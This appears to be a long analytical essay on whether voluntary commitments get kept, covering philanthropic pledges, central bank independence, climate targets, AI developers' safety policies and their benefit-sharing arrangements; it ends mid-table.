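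Buffett did not keep a narrower promise to give to the Gates Foundation, which Lake (2026) described as a "lifetime" pledge in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*. He had given the foundation shares every year since 2006, but he stopped in 2026, after giving it $48 billion, and redirected his donations to foundations run by his family (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). A donor can keep a promise to give to charity in general while redirecting billions away from a particular charity.

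Signatories also seem to face few consequences for withdrawing from the Giving Pledge. The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times that he had encouraged signatories to "unsign" it, and that most of those he had spoken to expressed regret. Angelo reported that only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, though the world now has more than 3,400 billionaires.

### Independent central banks

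If we can't rely on promisors, handing the decision to someone else might help. Central banks are the best place to test this, because governments have given them very different amounts of independence and economists can compare decades of inflation figures.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 developed countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Rogoff's theory of delegation had predicted that a strict central banker would let employment vary more. But Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to lower inflation without visibly worsening either.

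Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, offered a different explanation. Banks and other financial firms usually dislike inflation, and where they have political influence, they can push for both an independent central bank and low inflation. The two would then appear together even if the bank's legal independence did nothing to lower inflation. Posen concluded that making a central bank independent might not lower inflation for long in a country where no powerful group supported it.

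The early studies also had trouble measuring independence. Researchers had to turn the wording of laws into scores, and they combined years of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though central banks behave very differently under the two systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raised both objections and suggested that independence might be only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one.

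Later researchers could compare the same country before and after a reform, because so many governments changed their central bank laws. In the data used by the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, the number of advanced economies with strongly independent central banks rose from zero in the 1980s to 13 by 2003, while the number of emerging and developing economies with weakly independent ones fell from 32 to 6. The St. Louis Fed concluded that independence helped explain the fall in inflation much more in these poorer economies than in rich ones. *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil* (Masciandaro and Romelli, 2018) tracked changes in independence in 65 countries from 1972 to 2014 and also found a link between independence and lower inflation.

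Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that reform lowered inflation most where politicians faced moderate constraints, which helps explain why results differ between countries. Politicians under strong constraints already had little room to abuse monetary policy, and those under very weak constraints could ignore the new law.

Delegation therefore seems to work, but not through legal powers alone. A board that can stop an AI developer from releasing a model would need outside support, as central banks often have from the financial sector. The developer's investors are unlikely to provide it, since they would usually gain from the release. Governments, insurers or large customers worried about accidents might be better allies.

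### Would they have done it anyway?

Companies that set climate targets, billionaires who sign pledges and countries that make their central banks independent all choose to do so, and they may be the ones that would have behaved well without any promise. Suppose 60 of 100 companies with a climate target meet it, but 50 of those 60 would have cut their emissions as much without one. The success rate is 60%, but only ten companies met the target because they had set it.

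Laboratory experiments avoid most of this problem. In the California experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg included groups that couldn't send messages, which helps test whether players who promised were already more generous than those who didn't. In those groups, 34% of the Bs rolled. If the groups with and without messages were equally generous to begin with, and being able to send messages didn't affect the Bs who made no promise, then about 36% of the promisers would have rolled without promising. In fact, 79% did. Similarly, Vanberg found that students who had made a promise were no kinder to a new partner than students who hadn't. In these games, the promise itself seems to have changed what people did.

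Outside the laboratory, the evidence is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with 2020 targets were more valuable and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, so many might have cut emissions even without targets. George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge, but Forbes estimates that he has given away 76% of his fortune (Fortune, 2026). Posen's objection is the same problem applied to countries. The problem will also affect any study of the AI companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023.

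Selection matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a promise will be kept. If only sincere people sign, a signature is evidence that the promise will be kept, even if signing doesn't change anyone's behavior. But this holds only while insincere people have a reason not to sign. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had seen that companies were praised for setting targets and not penalized for missing them. An AI developer's voluntary promise may likewise be stronger evidence of sincerity when few rivals have made it than after it has become standard.

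### Precision, monitoring and the cost of a breach

Precise promises are easier to check, but someone still has to check them. Emissions targets had a number and a date, so researchers could estimate how many of their dropped targets companies would have missed. Few other people seem to have checked. The Giving Pledge has a number but no deadline before death, and people disagree about whether gifts to one's own foundation should count, so even careful researchers can't settle who is keeping it.

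Companies whose emissions received more media coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often, though those companies may differ in other ways. Requiring environmental disclosure looks less effective. In countries with mandatory disclosure, 34% of companies dropped their targets, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer to drop a target quietly rather than report missing it. They recommend fixed dates for announcing results, like those for earnings reports. An AI developer could do the same for its safety and benefit-sharing promises, and outsiders could treat silence on the date as a failure.

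People and companies often keep promises even when there is no penalty for breaking them. Most people who made promises in Vanberg's experiment kept them, and most companies with climate targets met them. But nobody in these studies had to give up nearly as much money as a windfall promise would require, or fall permanently behind a rival. The closest test is the Giving Pledge, which involves enormous sums. According to the available figures, most signatories who have died fell short of their pledges.

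## How AI developers have kept their safety commitments

AI developers made most of their safety commitments in 2023 or later, so the record is much shorter than it is for pensions. Some of these commitments have come due, and companies changed or withdrew several others before they were due.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publicly report the models' limitations. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

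*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

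The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
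| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a company produces by training a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two averages because they score Palantir inconsistently, with zero in their text and full marks in their table. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero.

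The table's top score, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is also misleading because companies that produce neither received full credit. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero on it. This seems harsh because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and especially harsh for security, where describing your defences can help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these promises publicly and could decide for themselves what to disclose. They also point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator.

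The rule is fair for measuring how much the public can verify, but the scores are a poor estimate of how many promises the companies kept. They could also be too high. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, and they credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnership with a child-safety group, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

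The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the promises better.

Developers promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed had not published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The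 scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and its changes are easier to follow than most because the company keeps the old versions online. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model was one that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security in place that would make its weights hard to steal. The company could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

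Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company wrote that it was adopting this policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which is about as close as a company can come to funding a promise of restraint in advance. The governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include that promise. A long pause would also be much more expensive now. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that commits the company for years.

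In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls, including a round of tests that was three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. The company deserves credit for reporting them, since outsiders would probably never have found out. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

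Anthropic also changed two other commitments just as they were about to constrain it. It had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't develop in distinct levels, and agreed instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that the change would not affect the risk much. Both arguments may be right, but a company that can revise its own standard just before having to meet it has a strong incentive to find reasons for doing so.

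### What version 3.0 changed

The largest revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop hackers working for a government is now only a recommendation for the industry.

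Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund stress. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

The new version added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. By April it had reported meeting two. The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

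Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk themselves. Version 3.0 defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. As of February, none of Anthropic's models had met that definition, though the company was running trial reviews.

It revised the policy four more times by July.

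| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; guaranteed complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

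Some of these changes strengthened the policy. For example, the Trust's new powers give someone other than management a way to start a review. The change to internal reports slightly weakened the policy, because fewer employees can now check what Anthropic has left out. That change was partly a response to the company's growth.

The research threshold is harder to judge, and Anthropic says it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, or if models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The first test would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

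### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by arguing that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. Developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead to regulation, but governments moved slowly.

The thresholds also proved ambiguous. Anthropic explained that its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one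 could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep the promise instead of quietly breaking it later, but he still counts it as a broken promise from which Anthropic had benefited.

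The original policy supports Anthropic on one point, since its text made clear that the policy wasn't permanent. The board could change it without the Trust's consent, as long as the board consulted the Trust and the company published the change before acting on it. Anthropic (2023) also called the commitments its "current best guess" and warned that it would almost certainly have to correct them.

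But the same document gave readers good reason to expect smaller changes. Anthropic wrote that most updates would be incremental. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Version 3.0 confirms this reading, since Anthropic writes there that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

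The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) complicates the critics' case because it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. But its opening still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception also depended on a rival going first, and in February 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

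On this evidence, Anthropic had always reserved the power it used, but had suggested it would use it this way only in an emergency. It never refused to carry out a pause that was due, but the board that would have had to uphold the pause requirement could also vote to remove it. The company announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Kydland and Prescott suggested two years' notice for changes to economic rules, but even a few months would have given employees and outsiders time to object.

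Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would eventually have found a way around. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic's position is also hard to reconcile with the promise it made in Seoul, which appears to require a company to stop regardless of what its rivals do. However, each company sets its own Seoul thresholds, so it could avoid a breach by moving them.

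### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

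OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This was a different promise, because "safety efforts" can include routine work on current products.

The original pledge gave a precise figure, 20%, but was hard to check because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team received. The pledge was also smaller than many people assumed, because it covered only computing power secured by that date. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one.

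Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security approvals, so the pledge may have cost it less than the contract's value suggests.

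In February 2025 Google removed its list of banned AI uses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should lead. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to military or intelligence work. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but these standards, which Google would interpret itself, replaced a ban that outsiders could understand.

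### Commitments that companies kept at a cost

Companies have also kept promises when they could have avoided them. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold that required them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the next report in February 2026, although it had concluded that the new model was still below the threshold at which its policy required a similar analysis. Neither promise was very expensive to keep, and Anthropic described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable.

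Anthropic lost more in a dispute with the US military that same month. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for this and concludes that he has more hope of a developer taking a stand now than of it keeping a promise to take one later.

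OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently paused work on or release of advanced models, but as far as outsiders can tell, neither company was carrying out an earlier promise. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training and testing its strongest models to concentrate on safety and security, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models.

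They are still evidence against the most cynical view, that developers will never give up an advantage for safety. In April Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models in almost any circumstances, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The current pause is too recent to show whether he was wrong.

### Promises that depend on rivals

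Version 3.0 is part of a wider move towards commitments that depend on what other developers do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

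These clauses respond to competitive pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its safety standards, others face market pressure to follow. A developer that promises unconditional restraint may therefore have to choose between breaking its word and falling behind its competitors. A conditional promise is easier to keep, but it can fail without anyone breaking it. If two developers each promise to pause once the other does, neither may ever pause.

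Two developers that both want a joint pause could keep racing because neither is confident enough that the other will pause. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each developer and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so pausing is better only if p is above one half. Good evidence about what the rival is doing would solve the problem.

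If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing becomes the better choice at any value of p. Evidence that the rival has paused is then no longer enough to make pausing the better choice. Each developer also has to expect that if it cheated, its rival would catch it and start racing again before the cheater had gained much.

Anthropic's current conditions for delaying development require a great deal of evidence. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match their level of protection, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't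 necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic decides whether each condition applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic had to keep its stronger safeguards unless a rival was moving ahead dangerously. Under the third, it adopts them only if it has a clear lead or knows that its rivals have strong protections too. A rival's secrecy therefore now frees Anthropic from safeguards it would have had to keep in 2025.

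### Could developers check on each other?

OpenAI's proposal of November 30 would replace developers' separate conditions with shared ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show before each step up that they had adequate safeguards. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass, so companies have nothing to comply with yet.

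OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten possible next words. A lower score means better predictions, and OpenAI wants to use the measure alongside other tests.

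Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks for rewards. This can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while building a far more capable system.

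The exchange did lead to some useful disclosure. OpenAI had decided to publish how its perplexity scores had changed over time, and Anthropic then published its own figures. Each company gave up only a little secrecy, and disclosures like these let a company find out whether a rival will reciprocate before anyone has to stop work.

Published figures aren't enough to check whether companies are obeying a limit that costs them money, because each company calculates its own. An outside evaluator would have to run the tests on text that no developer had seen. It would also need several other measures, so that a company couldn't satisfy the agreement by doing badly on just one. And it would have to know about every powerful model a company had, including unreleased ones.

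Outside evaluators may get access of that kind. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them permanent access like that of its employees, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to more intrusive access in 1987, when they let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that today's evaluators can look and warn but have no power to stop anything.

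They suggest that a developer should name the person who can order a stop, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish numbers that others can measure, and either test the stop under independent observation or admit that it has never done so. A conditional promise could meet the same standard if the agreement listed the companies it covered and set a date for each evaluation, and if the evaluator, rather than the developers, announced whether the condition had been met.

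The agreement would also need a rule for companies that refused to let the evaluator in. If a refusal immediately released everyone else, any one company could end the agreement by refusing. A better rule might keep the others bound for a fixed period, perhaps three months, while the evaluator investigated and governments pressured the company that refused. Developers would find that harder to accept, because each would risk falling three months behind.

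## What OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside for the public

Promises to share wealth should be easier to check than promises of restraint, because outsiders can count shares more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set aside shares worth roughly $100 billion or more for public purposes. They have given up very different amounts of control over those shares, and OpenAI has already replaced one version of its promise with another.

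### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with no shareholders, so it had to use whatever it earned for its charitable purpose. Its backers, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced commitments of $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, far too little to train large models.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and limited what investors could earn from it. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds. The non-profit would get everything above the limits. For example, if a first-round investor had put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $4 billion.

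This was close to a windfall clause, with a top rate of 100% instead of the 50% that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a year later. Investors had accepted the limits as part of their terms, which made this more than a public statement. But the non-profit could agree to change those terms, and investors could give it a reason to. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

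OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the deal. Musk had already sued over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins.

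### Was the stake worth more than the cap?

The answer depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. The table assumes that, under the cap, investors and employees were entitled to the first $1 trillion and the non-profit got nothing until they had received it. It also assumes that the company's value equals everything it will ever pay out, and that the Foundation's stake stays at 26%. It leaves out the warrant.

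| OpenAI's value | Public's share under the cap | Public's share under the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation when it made the exchange, the stake is clearly better for the public than what it replaced. At $10 trillion, the stake would be worth $6.4 trillion less than what it replaced. The warrant would make up some of that difference, but it would have to bring the Foundation nearly two-thirds of the company to make up all of it. OpenAI didn't announce how many shares the warrant covers.

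The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If investors and employees were entitled to only $300 billion, the Foundation would have received more under the cap than from its stake at any company value above about $405 billion, making the trade a bad one even at the valuation of the time. But press reports in 2023 described a plan to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $1 trillion limit would reach about $2.5 trillion after five years and $15.4 trillion after fifteen, so the Foundation might have received nothing from a company worth $10 trillion.

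OpenAI defended the exchange by arguing that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did when there were many strong competitors. It also said that it needed to raise enormous sums, which ordinary shares made easier, and that the Foundation would immediately own something valuable instead of a claim that might never pay out.

A coalition of former OpenAI employees, law professors and charities had campaigned against the restructuring because removing the caps, they objected, would give investors profits that OpenAI had promised to humanity. The caps mattered most if AI made one company extraordinarily rich, which is when people who had lost their jobs to AI would most need the money.

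Both sides have a point, because whether the cap or the stake was worth more to the public depends on how likely OpenAI was to pay out under the cap. For a rough calculation, suppose there is a 5% chance that OpenAI will be worth $10 trillion and a 95% chance that it will be worth $500 billion. With the $1 trillion limit, the cap is worth $450 billion to the public on average, and the stake is worth about $254 billion. The cap's value assumes that OpenAI would actually have paid out the $9 trillion above the limit. If the chance of that was below about 56%, the stake was the better deal.

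It seems doubtful that the chance was that high, since OpenAI gave up the cap when far less money was at stake. Even so, 26% wasn't necessarily a fair price. Investors badly wanted the cap removed, so a tough negotiator might have got more in return. The non-profit wasn't well placed to bargain hard, because almost the same people sat on its board and the company's after the exchange.

### What the Foundation has given so far

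The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The filing valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The holdings consisted of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The non-profit had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

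In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is harsh, because it had received the shares only two months earlier and couldn't sell them on a stock exchange. It has since given more, approving $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paying out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing.

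Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, the Foundation committed $25 billion to its first causes but set no deadline. The law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. But it isn't legally a private foundation, so its board can decide how quickly to give.

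The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes, which cover curing diseases, protecting society against AI's risks, and helping charities and communities use AI. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. His background may make him more willing than most to challenge the company.

The Foundation has the power to restrain OpenAI, but using it could be expensive because nearly everything the Foundation owns depends on the company's value. If its board made OpenAI delay a dangerous model and the delay cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity alone, fourteen times what it has approved in grants over the past eight months. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they would have less to spend on curing diseases. The Foundation could reduce this conflict of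 interest by selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, though it would then gain less if OpenAI's value rose sharply.

### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. This total combines the founders' 80% pledges, a programme that matches employees' donations, and the Public Benefit Fund, which is the only new part. The company did not say how much comes from the pledges and how much from the match, though the published share counts allow an estimate. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) pointed out this omission after comparing the announcement with the S-1.

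The Fund holds 846,840,960 shares, which were 5% of Anthropic's fully diluted total. That total counts existing shares and those that employees and others have a right to receive, and it was about 16.9 billion. The seven founders hold roughly 1.69 billion, so 80% of their holdings comes to about 1.35 billion, or 8% of the company. Subtracting the Fund's 5% and the founders' 8% from 20% leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the match.

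**The founders' pledges.** The founders first made these pledges when they started the company, before their shares were worth much. O'Keefe and colleagues thought firms should commit themselves at that stage, but the founders can still revoke these pledges. They could also fulfill the pledges by giving to private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity where the donor recommends grants. The money might then take decades to reach anyone, as with the Giving Pledge.

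Founders can also keep their voting power while giving away money. Sataua noted that each founder keeps a say over the founders' joint 50.1% of the votes as long as that founder holds at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had when the company listed. Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

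About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company matches their donations with shares of its own. In older job advertisements, Anthropic offered to give three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's shares. In later ones, it offered one for one, on up to a quarter. Under the first offer, someone with $1 million of shares could have directed up to $2 million to charity, by giving $500,000 and receiving a match of $1.5 million. Under the second, the maximum is $500,000.

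Anthropic's matching of employee donations is less famous than the founders' pledges but more credible. The company recorded $541 million of expenses for it in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. Employees who joined because of the offer would notice if the company stopped matching their gifts, and would have reason to complain. Once a charity owns the shares, neither the employee nor Anthropic can simply take them back.

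Anthropic still wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company. Until the board approves rules for governing the Fund, the board decides who gets the money. The board can also transfer or sell the Anthropic shares that the Fund holds. Anthropic doesn't count these shares as outstanding in its accounts, because it still owns them through the Fund.

Anthropic said it chose this form over a charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. That flexibility is useful because an American charity generally has to help people who are poor or otherwise in need, which could make it difficult to pay everyone in an occupation that AI had disrupted. But Anthropic could have kept that flexibility and still put the shares in a trust it didn't control.

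Anthropic promised to publish the Fund's structure and governance "in the coming months". Its announcement also made the contribution subject to stockholder approval and ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. The S-1, filed eight days later, reported that Anthropic had contributed the shares but mentioned neither a stockholder vote nor the ban on political uses. A vote may well have taken place, and omitting the ban doesn't cancel it. Still, companies are legally liable for misleading investors in an S-1, so including the ban there would have made it more credible.

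### When the Fund can grow

The board may add up to 2% of Anthropic's shares to the Fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The starting point is the offer price of $83, so the first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. Fortune reported that by December 4, 2026 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. They would need to rise about 3% more to reach the first milestone.

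The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must be above it too. The 90-day test stops a brief jump in the price from triggering a contribution. Anthropic listed on November 19, so it can't meet that test before about April 2027.

If the board used every step, the Fund would hold about 7% of the company after the first milestone and 9% after the second. If the share price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones and the Fund would hold about 15%. The public's share would therefore grow as Anthropic became richer, as it would under a windfall clause.

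But the board doesn't have to use any of the steps. At the first milestone, a 2% contribution would be worth about $42 billion and would slightly dilute every other shareholder. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the awards that technology companies give their executives for raising the share price, and said it was directing that equity to the public instead. However, an executive's award normally vests when the company hits the target, so the executive can sue for the shares, whereas Anthropic's board would still decide how much, if anything, to give the public.

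| Arrangement | Have the assets moved? | Who can revoke it? | Who supervises it? | Payout rule | Exposure to the company's own shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
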